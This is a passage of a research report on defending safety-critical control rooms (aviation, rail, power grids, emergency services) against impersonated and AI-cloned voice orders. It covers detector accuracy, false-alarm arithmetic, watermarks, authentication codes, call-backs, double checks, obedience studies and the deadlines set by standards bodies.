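A detector's average error rate can also hide a weakness. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) presents an academic system with an overall equal error rate (EER) of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. Its EER ranged from 0.48% to 7.74% depending on how the fake was made, but only from 2.88% to 4.48% across different kinds of compression. This system had more trouble with unfamiliar voice generators than with compressed audio.

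### Telephones, noise and radio

Telephones and radios remove high frequencies that some detectors rely on. In *SONAR* (2025), a detector's equal error rate (EER) rose from about 6% to roughly 50%, no better than guessing, as researchers reduced the audio's sampling rate from 16 to 4 kHz. This lowered the highest frequency the audio could preserve from 8 to 2 kHz. Aircraft radio carries speech up to about 2.5 or 2.7 kHz, according to Trnka and colleagues, which is much closer to the limit at which the detector failed.

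Training detectors on similar audio helps considerably. *SONAR* reports that such training restored most of the lost accuracy. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, training on fakes that had passed through telephone networks improved accuracy by 57% on a real-world test, and helped more than a larger model did. Detectors without such training can still fail badly. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) found that unfamiliar telephone compression raised a simple detector's EER from 9.5% to 23.5%.

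The strongest detectors now cope well with ordinary telephone compression. Selvarajan and colleagues tested ARCAS on more than 5.6 million recordings from ten public collections, without adjusting it for any of them:

| Speech tested | EER |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5, uncompressed | 0.05% |
| ASVspoof 5, compressed as on a 2G or 3G call | 0.13% |
| Speech from YouTube | 5.42% |
| Social-media clips in 14 languages | 11.05% |
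| Speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded again | 16.29% |

Detectors have more trouble with room acoustics and uncontrolled recording conditions. ARCAS caught only 58% of the re-recorded fakes at its default threshold, although it still passed more than 99% of the re-recorded genuine speech. Dowerah and colleagues found that adding echoes raised the EER of three leading open-source detectors by about half. A control room should therefore connect a detector directly to the radio or telephone line, because a microphone near a loudspeaker would also pick up the room's echoes.

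False alarms can also be much more common for some groups of speakers. In one of the ten collections, ARCAS flagged 22.3% of genuine Polish speech as fake, but no more than 4.4% in any of the other seven languages. We can't infer from this how it would treat a Polish controller speaking English. Still, an international service would need to measure false alarms separately for different accents, languages and types of radio, because a low average can hide a high rate for some crews.

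Detectors also often miss small edits. When researchers changed a single word in a genuine recording, ARCAS detected the change about a third of the time. This matters most to investigators who examine a recording after an incident, because a recording that raises no alarm may still have been altered.

No one appears to have published a test of a synthetic speech detector on air traffic radio. It is less clear whether anyone has run such a test on railway or dispatch audio. The radio tests by Trnka and colleagues used only human voices. *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) describes artificial controller speech and 963 real transmissions from Daytona Beach International Airport, but its purpose was to improve speech recognition. Similar material could be used to test detectors.

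Better evidence on telephone lines may come soon. Podonos has released versions of its clips with telephone compression, including types used on 2G networks. Europe's current railway radio is based on 2G. No results were available by early November 2026.

Speed is another problem on live channels. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most detectors are designed for complete recordings. Modulate's detector can analyse live audio, but it needs 2.5 seconds of speech to produce its first result. By then, a pilot on an air traffic frequency may have heard a short order in full.

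### How many alarms would be false?

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a country has 44,000 flights a day, each involving 50 radio transmissions, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine speech:

44,000 × 50 = 2,200,000 transmissions a day

2,200,000 × 1% = 22,000 false alarms a day

Suppose also that one transmission a day is fake and the detector catches 99% of fakes. Only about one alarm in 22,000 would then be caused by a fake. Known cases of radio impostors are far rarer than one a day, so the true proportion would probably be even lower.

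For a single controller on a frequency with 150 transmissions an hour, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every 40 minutes. At 0.1%, roughly the best rate on the Podonos leaderboard, it means one about every seven hours. A controller could probably tolerate that, but would have good reason to assume that each alarm was false.

To average only one false alarm a day, a national system would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 2.2 million. Current benchmarks are far too small to demonstrate this. The Podonos test contains 2,262 genuine clips, and even a detector that flagged none of them as synthetic could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.13%, at the usual 95% confidence level, or around 2,900 false alarms a day.

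Services could measure a detector's false alarms without making any fake voices. Many already record their channels, so they could run the detector on months of genuine speech and count the alarms. This would show whether false alarms were rare enough for staff to tolerate, but not how many cloned voices the detector missed.

Screening only rare orders with serious consequences makes the numbers much better. Suppose one transmission in 1,000 belongs to this group and the day's fake is among them:

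| Transmissions screened each day | False-alarm rate | False alarms each day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200,000 | 1% | 22,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 2,200,000 | 0.1% | 2,200 | About 1 in 2,200 |
| 2,200 | 1% | 22 | About 1 in 23 |
| 2,200 | 0.1% | 2 | About 1 in 3 |

An alarm that is real one time in three, or even one time in 23, is well worth a call-back. But screening only the important orders misses any fake among the others, and a person or a program has to recognise the important ones first. In aviation that would probably require speech recognition, which makes mistakes on a noisy channel. Clearances to cross a runway are also routine at many airports, so the group might be much larger than one in 1,000.

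Detection software suits railways better. Permission to pass a signal at red is rare, and in Europe the signaller announces the form before dictating it, so staff know when to start the check. The exchange also gives the detector far more than 2.5 seconds of speech. The train is normally stationary, and a false alarm would cause a short delay.

### Watermarks in synthetic speech

Companies that make speech generators can add a watermark to everything their software produces, and a decoder can then recognise the speech as synthetic. With the tower watermark that engineers have proposed for aircraft radio, the genuine speaker adds the mark instead.

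Speech on an operational channel may go through compression, static and filtering, any of which could damage a watermark. King describes WavMark, whose designers trained a neural network to make marks that survive lossy compression, added noise, echoes and filtering. This training does not prove that a mark would survive a particular channel. Aircraft radio, for example, combines a narrow frequency range with noise and distortion, so a service would need to test the marks on its own equipment before relying on them.

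Finding a watermark would be good evidence that software produced the speech, but it would not prove bad intent, since some genuine callers rely on a synthetic voice. A missing watermark would not show whether the speech is genuine, because the generator's maker may never have added one or the channel may have destroyed it. King calls watermarking a mature technology but says it is hard to know how widely speech products use it. An impostor could also choose a product without it.

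### Should a service use a detector?

A detector needs no cooperation from the person at the other end, so a control room could install one without waiting for thousands of aircraft or callers to get new equipment. This is a large advantage over digital signatures. Detection is also fast once there is enough audio. Neural Defend reports that both versions of ARCAS averaged about a tenth of a second per clip. On clear recordings, the best detectors are now far better than human listeners.

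Speaker verification and synthetic speech detection work better together. The impostors at Roanoke and Melbourne spoke in their own voices, so even a perfect synthetic speech detector would have let them through. Speaker verification might have caught them, but it is vulnerable to cloned voices. ASVspoof 5 included a separate contest for systems that had to reject both human impostors and fakes. Its scoring weighted each kind of error by how harmful and how frequent it was assumed to be, so lower scores were better. Verification alone scored 0.69, while the best combined system scored 0.08.

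The first objection to a warning light is the risk of false alarms. If it regularly flashed during real orders, it could make controllers doubt genuine calls even more than the formal hoax procedure that worried Airservices Australia would. Staff might also learn to ignore the light.

Staff may also make the opposite mistake and treat the absence of an alarm as approval, when the detector may have missed a clone from a new generator. This is more likely with equipment that is hard to update. First place on the Podonos leaderboard changed three times in five releases between May and October 2026, whereas aviation systems typically take decades to develop. Software in a ground control room could be updated for new generators much more easily than certified equipment in a cockpit.

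Detectors therefore make most sense on telephone lines between control rooms and in formal railway exchanges. These calls are relatively few and contain enough speech to analyse, and staff often have a minute to check. An alarm could prompt the person receiving the call to ring back on a known number, without interrupting the audio. Detectors are much harder to justify on a busy air traffic frequency, at least until somebody measures their error rates on real radio speech. Emergency call centres have the least to gain, because they have to respond to doubtful calls anyway.

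## Do codes, call-backs and second approvals work when a voice is copied?

In January 1967, someone phoned the guard bunkers at Camp Holloway, a US base in Vietnam. The guards thought the caller sounded exactly like their commander, Vega. The caller said hot food was coming and asked how many bunkers there were and how many men were in each. One guard began to answer, but another told him to stop because Vega should already know. The caller hung up, and Vega later confirmed that he had not made the call.

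The story comes from *Counterinsurgency Lessons Learned No. 64* (1967), a report by the US military command in Vietnam. NSA's *History Today* (2014), a much later summary, attributes the discovery to a problem with the communication. The 1967 report is probably more reliable on this point because it dates from the year of the incident and quotes the guard.

A human mimic copied a commander's voice well enough to deceive people who knew it, but a guard caught him by thinking about what the real commander would know. Codes, call-backs and second approvals make this kind of check routine. A better voice clone does not directly weaken these measures, but they only work if people use them.

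### Codes for an open channel

A fixed codeword can still work on an open channel if operators use it only once. Under CCEB's *Communications Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures* (2016), the radio rules shared by the armed forces of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, operators may say a codeword openly to start a prearranged plan because they don't intend to use it again.

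A speaker can include a changing code in the order, so one transmission can reach many stations. A challenge and response is stronger, but it takes two more transmissions and is awkward when an order goes to 20 aircraft at once.

| Spoken code | What eavesdroppers learn | Extra transmissions | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed password | The password | None | One prearranged order |
| Changing code | A code that soon expires | None | Orders to one station or many |
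| Challenge and response | The answer to a question that should not be repeated | Two | An important order to one station |

Under the allied rules, operators on unencrypted channels must authenticate when they join an established network, suspect a transmission is false, give instructions that affect the tactical situation, or cancel a message in plain language. The rules do not require a code for every message, and they instruct operators not to challenge one another unnecessarily.

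The rules suggest allowing about 30 seconds for an answer. A station that answers wrongly gets a new challenge, and after three failures the others ignore it. The station that issued the challenge should expect a challenge in return, unless its identity is already clear.

Allowing three attempts gives people room for honest mistakes without helping a guesser much. With 1,000 equally likely answers to each challenge, someone guessing at random would succeed within three attempts about 0.3% of the time. But a legitimate operator who needed all three could take a minute and a half, which is far too long for an aircraft about to land.

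Even a quick exchange is costly if it happens often. Suppose half of the 150 transmissions an hour on a busy air traffic frequency are orders, and a code adds ten seconds to each:

75 orders × 10 seconds = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes of every hour

Using codes for only five orders an hour would take 50 seconds, which is more realistic. But everyone would have to agree in advance which orders need a code, because otherwise an impostor's order without one would not seem unusual.

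### Why soldiers did not use their codes

The best evidence on spoken codes in practice comes from the Vietnam War. *Working Against the Tide* (Wolfe, Schmidt and Thompson, 1970), a once-secret history of US communications security, cites an army list of 73 known attempts between January 1964 and July 1967 to deceive US Army units by imitating friendly communications. At least 23 partly succeeded. *Working Against the Tide* blames this mainly on operators, who usually failed to authenticate properly.

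The 1967 report describes an operator who learned this by experience. A station calling itself LIMELIGHT asked him when the helicopters were leaving in the morning, and he answered. When he realised he had given the wrong time, he called the real LIMELIGHT to correct it and found that nobody there had asked. The false station called again two days later, and he asked it to authenticate, which it could not do.

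In March 1967 a convoy asked for an air strike on a suspected enemy position. Somebody on the channel claimed to be the local district chief and warned that friendly troops were in the area. Nobody asked him to authenticate. The strike was cancelled and the convoy was ambushed. A false stop order is often only a nuisance, but it can do serious harm when people depend on the action it prevents.

The report calls authentication "by far" the most effective defence. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than that wording suggests, because the report does not compare how often deceptions succeeded with and without a challenge, and nobody could count those that went unnoticed.

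Operators sometimes failed to authenticate for reasons other than carelessness. Each station needed the current tables, and HistoryNet describes pallet loads of codes and authentication tables going to Vietnam and other commands around the world. Most personnel served for one year, so experienced operators kept leaving. A civil scheme would be even harder to run, because it would have to supply airlines from many countries and replace the codes whenever somebody lost a copy.

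Changing identifiers also caused problems under pressure. A signal officer told Wolfe and colleagues that his division had changed all its call signs at once, then changed them back because of the confusion. Soldiers could summon a medical helicopter by calling "DUSTOFF" on a frequency everybody knew. The officer accepted that the enemy might be listening, but thought the fixed name had saved many lives. A call sign is not an authentication code, but a wounded soldier would have had just as much trouble finding that day's code.

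Practice could help, but exercises give people little incentive to practise authentication. According to the allied rules, the need for good authentication is less obvious in training than in war. Civil services have a similar problem because impostors are so rare. A controller who had used a code only once, in a classroom five years earlier, would probably be slow to use it in an emergency.

### Calling back on a known number

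Suppose a power-station operator gets an odd order by telephone from someone who sounds like the regional dispatcher. To call back, the operator hangs up, dials the dispatcher's number from the station's own directory, and asks whoever answers to confirm the order.

The call-back number has to come from a record that existed before the suspicious call. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud using generative AI, rules out any number or link supplied during the conversation, because an impostor could have chosen it. *The Voice That Sounded Like Authority*, by the aviation safety company Wyvern, gives the same advice for any request with operational or financial consequences. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) recommends confirming unusual requests through a separate trusted channel.

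The number or name on a telephone's display is not a safe substitute for these checks. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of ten versions of an automated scam call on 3,000 work numbers at a US university, 300 for each version. The calls asked for the last four digits of the recipient's Social Security number. For one version, the university's telephone department made the display show "W-2 Administration", a convincing but invented office name based on a US tax form. The team concluded that a false caller ID significantly increased the number of people who entered digits.

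A call-back depends on a correct directory and a secure line. At Camp Holloway, a guard answered a caller's question about his own bunker but became suspicious when the caller asked about the others. He rang the commander of the relief, who knew nothing about the call, and a check then showed that somebody had tapped the bunker's line. The call-back exposed the impostor, but only after the guard had given away some information, and it would have been less reliable if it had gone over the tapped line.

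The main limitation of call-backs is the time they take. If finding the number, getting an answer and confirming the order takes two minutes, a stationary train is delayed by two minutes, but an airliner flying at 250 knots travels about eight nautical miles. The airliner's crew also has no telephone line to the controller. Call-backs therefore suit telephone orders between fixed sites, particularly orders to start something that can safely wait.

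A caller's reaction to the check can also be informative. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) proposes a scheme for labelling deceptive conversations that counts avoiding verification as a warning sign. It also allows for genuinely urgent requests from people whose identity has been verified. A real dispatcher may be irritated by a call-back during a storm, so irritation alone should not be treated as proof of deception. But an operator who skips the check because the caller says "there's no time" loses its protection just when an impostor would want them to.

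### When two checks are really one

A second approval means that two people must accept an order before anyone carries it out. Confirmation over a separate channel means that the same order, or a check of it, arrives by another route. Both are useful because an impostor may be able to deceive one person or use one channel, but not two. How much they help depends on whether the checks can fail for the same reason:

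chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose two supervisors each miss one false order in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in 100. If the second supervisor simply trusts the first, the pair misses one in ten. If the second catches half of what the first missed, the pair misses one in 20.

A second approval is a weak check if both approvers hear the same convincing call. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* recommends that each approver verify the request through a separate channel, on the grounds that deceiving two people independently is much more work. The paper is about fraud and does not report a test of this in a control room.

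Two channels can also share a source. If a hoax caller deceives an ambulance dispatcher, the crew will receive the same false report by radio and on their screen.

Soldiers in Vietnam exposed several false orders by checking with a separate source. In December 1966 a South Vietnamese patrol received a radio order to move to a new position. The caller used the right call signs and nobody asked for a code, but the patrol leader was suspicious and sent a runner back to the compound. No one there had given the order. In January 1968 an intruder with an apparently Australian accent spent nearly ten hours on a US battalion's channel and gave evasive answers to challenges. The battalion's commander, Henchman, learned through other communications that no Australian units were in the province.

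The staff at Camp Holloway checked requests more carefully when a mistake would be more dangerous. In January 1967, their switchboard received a request to light up an area near one of their patrols, and they did so. In a similar call, someone then requested high explosive at the same place and left the staff no chance to authenticate the caller. The staff contacted the patrol, which was inside the target area and had not made the request. Shelling the area could have killed the patrol, whereas firing an unnecessary flare was a tolerable mistake.

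Hospitals have studied second checks much more closely than control rooms have. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite observations in which nurses did the required check for between about 50% and almost 100% of doses. The check was often not independent. Each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

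Simulations can show how much of a check people skip. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% did.

Second checks may still prevent some errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs when two people checked and 2.98 when one did. That is 29% fewer errors, but about 1,160 drugs must be checked twice to prevent one error, and the study's researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically. An earlier review cited by Zhao and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

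These studies concern honest mistakes, and an impostor's order might be easier or harder to catch. But they suggest that a second person's signature is poor evidence that the person checked anything. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving double checks for higher-risk situations and making sure that a second person is available. This would suit control rooms too, since few could spare someone to approve every order.

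### Do staff follow the rules under pressure?

The best-known experiment on telephone orders took place in a hospital in the 1960s. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses, none of whom had met him, and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug, which was actually a harmless placebo. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form in ten minutes. Hospital rules banned telephone orders for drugs, but 21 of the nurses began to comply before an observer stopped them.

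Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that only one nurse asked who the caller was and why he was on the ward. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. When researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 predicted they would refuse. Managers therefore have reason to be cautious when staff are confident they would always ring back.

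The review compares this result with later studies by Rank and Jacobson, Delaloye, and Violato:

| Study | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hofling, 1966 | An unknown "doctor" telephones an order for an overdose of an unfamiliar drug | 21 of 22 nurses began to comply |
| Rank and Jacobson, 1977 | A caller uses a real doctor's name; the drug is familiar and nurses can consult colleagues | 2 of 18 nurses prepared to comply |
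| Delaloye, 2020 | A senior doctor gives a wrong drug order in a simulated emergency | 24 of 48 teams followed it |
| Violato, 2022 | A senior doctor keeps attempting a failing procedure in a simulation | 21 of 59 students did not directly challenge him |

The 1977 result is encouraging for services worried about cloned voices. The caller gave a name the nurses knew, yet far fewer obeyed than in 1966. Knowing the drug and being able to ask a colleague may have protected them better than doubts about the caller's identity would have. But the researchers changed several conditions at once and tested only 18 nurses, so we can't tell which change mattered.

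The simulations probably give a better idea of how people respond to a superior today, although they also have flaws. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the primary report of the 2022 study, notes that the actors tended to be dismissive when they should have been authoritative. This may have made them easier to challenge, so a more forceful supervisor might silence more people.

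*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in scam calls, cites earlier research in which people in a hurry relied on mental shortcuts instead of checking systematically. It also cites evidence that people often comply with scam callers despite voicing suspicion. A rule that relies on staff to act on their suspicions could therefore fail even when they notice something wrong.

Warning staff about telephone scams helps, but perhaps not for long. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had students phone 48 researchers at a Dutch university, claim that the researchers' computers were sending spam, and ask them to download and run a program. Some staff had earlier received a leaflet about telephone scams and a card holder with the words "Verify all requests".

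In the comparison group, 12 of 26 people complied (46%). One week after the warning, only 1 of 11 did (9%), but two weeks after it, 6 of 11 did (55%). With only 11 people in each warned group, one person could change a result by nine percentage points. The team also moved people who did not remember the warning into the comparison group, so the groups were no longer fully random. These results don't establish that every warning wears off in two weeks, but relying on one leaflet a year is not safe.

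Larger studies of email scams are also discouraging. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month randomised experiment with 19,500 healthcare employees, in which training did little to reduce the risk of falling for a scam. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reached a similar conclusion with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. Operational staff who practise a specific call-back may do better than office workers who take a general course, but this needs testing.

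Managers can make it easier for staff to check orders by accepting checks on their own. The nurses in the 1966 experiment said that doctors became seriously annoyed when someone refused a telephone order. Wyvern advises verifying unexpected, urgent or unusual requests regardless of the caller's rank. If a plant manager thanks an operator for ringing back, the next operator has less reason to fear doing it. There appears to be no public experiment on controllers, signallers or grid operators who receive orders in a cloned voice.

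### Frauds stopped by a question

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, with the same southern Italian accent. The caller wanted help with an urgent and confidential transaction. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, according to Fortune (2024), which relied on unnamed people because Ferrari declined to comment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* gives essentially the same account.

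The question was an improvised challenge and response, and it worked because the two men shared a recent memory that the impostor did not have. But the executive asked it only after becoming suspicious, so the case does not show what would have happened with a flawless clone. A service that wants this protection should decide whether to verify an order based on what the order would do, even if the voice sounds perfect.

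A personal question could help two grid dispatchers who talk every day confirm each other's identity, but not a pilot and a controller who have never met. A tired supervisor may forget a conversation from last week, so a wrong answer is a good reason to call back but not proof of an impostor. The question is useless if the answer is public or in an email that others can read.

Cases like Ferrari's can't be used to estimate how often such questions work, because companies may not disclose frauds that succeed. These cases also involve payments, which can usually wait an hour, while many operational orders can't. However, control-room staff often have more ways to check an order than an executive who is asked for a secret payment.

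Business Aviation Insider's *Fly Phishing* quotes Joshua Crumbaugh, the head of a security company, on another case, in which a fraudster waited until an executive was on a company aircraft and could not be reached to confirm a request. The fraudster then posed as the chief executive and persuaded a colleague to send $25 million. Crumbaugh does not name the company, so the details are hard to check, and he sells protection against such frauds. Control rooms have an advantage because they are normally staffed at all hours. An operator can ring the room and ask whoever holds the post to confirm the order, even if the person whose voice they heard has gone home.

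## What do standards bodies require, and by when?

A control room can start using call-backs on its own, but a check built into a radio or data link works only if both ends follow the same standard. Most technical standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. As of December 2026, no international standard appears to require civil controllers, railway signallers or emergency dispatchers to prove who they are when they speak. The rules with firm dates mostly cover data links, telephone numbers and how organisations manage security.

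### Aviation's new network

ICAO's 193 member states must follow its standards or tell it where their own rules differ. ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) lists updated requirements for aviation's internet-protocol network, including its security. These requirements have applied since 27 November 2025.

ICAO's *Proposed amendment to Annex 10, Volume III related to ATN/IPS* (2023), the draft sent to states for comment, allows either the new internet protocols or an older set, so the date is not a deadline for adopting the new ones. Under the draft, computers that support security services must be able to authenticate each other and the source of each message. The draft lists "phantom controllers" among the threats this would guard against, but it leaves the level of security to local policy. The adopted wording may differ.

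The draft also covers voice calls over internet protocol, but only on the ground, including telephone calls between control units and the link from a unit to its radio station. It does not change the radio link from the station to the aircraft, so an impostor with a transmitter could bypass the new protection. The draft recommends that ground telephone systems show who is calling, but it does not mention synthetic speech.

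Further ICAO changes to data link operations have applied since 26 November 2026. Their stated aim is consistency rather than authentication. CAAF's *Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol II* (2026), a notice from Fiji's aviation authority, says that differing technical solutions and procedures make it harder for systems to work together.

Other parts of the network have no deadline. ICAO (2026) told a meeting of Asia-Pacific states that its latest technical manual adopts IPv6, the current version of the internet's addressing system, but that there is no timeline for introducing it. The standards for LDACS, the planned radio link with built-in security, should apply from 2028 if work goes to plan. States and airlines could then start using LDACS but would not have to install it.

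RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are industry bodies that write matching technical standards for equipment makers. EUROCAE's *WG-108* lists a September 2023 standard on how the parts of the system should work together and an October 2024 standard on the internet protocols it should use. According to EUROCAE's *New Publication*, the second was developed jointly with RTCA for use in both American and European airspace.

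Both standards are voluntary. EUROCAE's *ED-315* recommends complying with the 2023 standard as "one means" of ensuring that the system works, and suggests using it for early development and prototypes. The working group has no more meetings scheduled. Manufacturers therefore already have much of the technical detail they need, and most of the remaining obstacles are of other kinds.

### Certificates that cross borders

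ICAO is developing a shared trust framework so that aircraft and control centres from different countries can rely on each other's certificates. ICAO's *International Aviation Trust Framework (IATF)* describes it as a set of policies, requirements and best practices for exchanging digital information.

The framework rests on three manuals. *Trust Framework Panel (TFP) Progress Report* (Kanada and Lu, 2026) gave their status in January. ICAO had published the first, on information security, although four of its 17 chapters were incomplete, including the one on responding to incidents. ICAO's expert panel had approved the second, a common policy for certificates. The third, on how to set up a trust framework, was still under discussion.

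ICAO's *SWIM related Information Security* gave December 2025 as the planned date for the third manual. In July 2026 the panel's secretary still listed it as "forthcoming" in a presentation (Goodfellow, 2026, *TFP Briefing*). The panel does not meet again until May 2027.

These manuals are guidance. According to Goodfellow's *Trust Framework Panel Update and Work Items* (2025), the certificate policy gives minimum requirements that organisations can compare with their own, and the panel based it on 20 existing policies. Kanada and Lu's list of possible uses includes controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), digital pilot licences and satellite navigation, but not spoken instructions.

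### European and American plans for aviation

Since 22 February 2026, Europe's main new duty has required airlines, air traffic service providers and many other aviation organisations to identify and manage information-security risks that could affect safety. *Part-IS is now fully applicable* (Papageorgiou, 2026) describes this as the final stage of a set of rules called Part-IS. A companion regulation, mainly for aircraft manufacturers and airports, has applied since 16 October 2025 (EASA, *FAQ n.139292*).

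Part-IS is binding throughout the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) includes authenticity in its definition of information security, but it does not require voice checks or mention synthetic speech. The definition refers to "network and information systems", so lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a hoaxer using an analogue transmitter. An air traffic provider would still be sensible to include impostors in its risk assessment, because a false order can affect safety whatever equipment carries it.

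Europe is also expanding text instructions before authentication is ready. Aircraft that receive their first airworthiness certificate after 31 December 2027 and fly above 28,500 feet will have to support the present version of CPDLC or an equivalent. Researchers showed in 2026 that this version accepts false messages. Airliners often fly for more than 20 years, so some of these aircraft could still be in use in the late 2040s, though airlines may upgrade their equipment before then.

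The United States is replacing much of its ground equipment. The FAA's *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the end of 2028 as the deadline. By June 2026, a year into the programme, the FAA had installed more than 3,000 digital radios and planned to replace 25,000 by 2028. If the first 3,000 count towards that total, the FAA would have to install about 730 a month to finish on time, roughly three times its average so far.

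The FAA is also replacing the switches that connect controllers to radios and telephone lines. Flying reports a contract for up to 462 new switches, which will carry voice over internet protocol. The government had previously expected this work to last until 2037 or 2038. Washington Examiner's *Air traffic control overhaul gains ground as safety concerns persist* (2026) quotes the transportation secretary warning that the programme could stall without more funding from Congress.

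The new digital radios will not necessarily let pilots check who is speaking. The FAA describes their benefits as clearer and more reliable communication, and aircraft will still have analogue receivers. In *Safety first*, Bösendorfer-Baldun (2026), who works for Frequentis, a seller of voice systems to air traffic services, writes that the new US system follows a "zero trust" approach in which every voice transmission must be verified. This verification could protect the ground network, but it would not prove the controller's identity to a crew. The GAO found that the FAA's zero-trust plan fully matched only three of seven recommended practices.

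### Railway radio

The specifications for FRMCS, the 5G-based railway radio, are nearly complete. EU-Rail (2026), a public-private partnership for railway research, expected version 3 around the end of 2026. Computer Weekly's *PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe on track for 5G-based railway comms* gives 2027 for the completed standard and 2028 for the first commercial use. The two completion dates may refer to different milestones, because railways still need to test equipment after the specification appears.

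FRMCS enters EU law through the technical specifications for interoperability, binding rules that allow trains to cross borders. The 2023 rules for train control and signalling included an early FRMCS specification that was suitable for prototypes but not for equipping a whole network, so a later revision will have to add the finished one. The rules cover the devices and networks used for railway voice radio but do not mention synthetic speech.

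The Polish railway and the equipment maker Ericsson plan to test FRMCS for two years on a track near Wrocław. Poland is still installing GSM-R on its main network, so it will have a new 2G system in service when commercial FRMCS begins.

When GSM-R ends depends more on supplier support than on law. Suppliers have generally promised support until at least 2030, and some railways plan to keep the system until about 2035. Global Railway Review estimated in late 2025 that about 120,000 km of European railway still used it. EU-Rail expects GSM-R and its successor, FRMCS, to operate together for a long time, with trains carrying equipment for both.

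### Emergency calls and radios

In the United States, large phone companies have had to sign calls on their internet-based networks since June 2021, and most smaller ones now must too. Older networks cannot carry these signatures. In April 2025 the FCC proposed that companies still using older networks adopt another method of authenticating caller ID. They would have two years to comply after a final rule took effect. The FCC has also proposed stricter rules on grading calls. Neither proposal has been adopted.

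Next-generation 911 has no single national deadline. Under rules the FCC adopted in 2024, once a local authority's network is ready, it asks phone companies to deliver emergency calls in the new format. The companies then have six or 12 months to do so, depending on their type. A prepared region can therefore switch quickly, even though the call centre in the next county may still use older equipment.

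These rules authenticate telephone numbers and do not assess voices. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a separate American law, passed in 1991, on unwanted calls. That law prohibits calling emergency lines with an artificial voice unless there is a real emergency or the recipient has agreed to the call. It gives prosecutors and regulators another way to pursue hoaxers, but does not help call-takers recognise them.

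P25 and TETRA, the radio standards for emergency crews, are voluntary until an agency writes them into a contract. ETSI released revised TETRA standards with new encryption algorithms in October 2022. P25's committees have been working on encryption that also hides radio identifiers and control messages. Neither has a common deadline for agencies to upgrade, and neither includes a check for synthetic speech.

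### Power grids and industrial plants

A binding standard for spoken orders, COM-002-4, has applied to grid operators in North America since July 2016. It requires the receiver to repeat an operating instruction.

A separate NERC standard protects data that control centres exchange about the state of the grid. Its latest version, CIP-012-2, took effect in July 2026, but companies may leave spoken communications out of their protection plans. Neither this standard nor the binding one for speech requires operators to authenticate callers.

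Since 2009, NRC security rules have required US nuclear plants to have procedures for verifying warnings of an aircraft threat. This is the clearest binding requirement to check a caller in any of these sectors, but it covers a very rare kind of call and does not mention synthetic speech.

The IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems are voluntary and cover access to equipment, not orders given by telephone. The IEC revises them one part at a time. It published a new edition of the part for companies that run plants in 2024. The requirements for individual components date from 2019, and a European amendment to them is in draft. Companies may have more reason to follow the standards after 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose binding security requirements on most digital products sold in the EU.

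### Rules about synthetic speech

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide software for generating synthetic audio to mark the output in a form that other software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The requirement has applied to new products since 2 August 2026. Under an amendment that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026, products already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

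The Act requires the makers of speech generators to mark their output, but it does not require control rooms to look for the marks. Impostors can avoid products that add marks, but the rule could still make casual misuse of commercial products easier to detect.

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, works on media authenticity with two other standards bodies, ISO and IEC. In July 2025 their joint group published an overview of existing standards for tracing the origin of media and detecting fakes. The group's work covers audio and deepfakes, but it is voluntary and mainly concerns content such as recordings and videos. It sets no date for authenticating live speech on an operational channel.

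### Why change is slow

International agreement takes years even when the technology exists. ICAO sent out its proposal for the internet-protocol network in July 2023 and accepted comments until the following January. ICAO (2025) announced that its governing council had adopted new communication standards in April 2025. The network requirements applied that November, nearly 28 months after the proposal went out, and the experts who wrote the proposal had already done years of work. An international standard that named a particular synthetic speech detector could therefore be out of date before it applied.

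Certificates raise political questions as well as technical ones. ICAO's *Review Outcomes of ANSIA TF/1* (2026) describes the first meeting of an Asia-Pacific group that is trying to set up a regional trust framework. Japan compared three ways to connect national certificate systems:

- A single regional authority would be simple, but a failure there could affect everyone, and states may not want to give up control.
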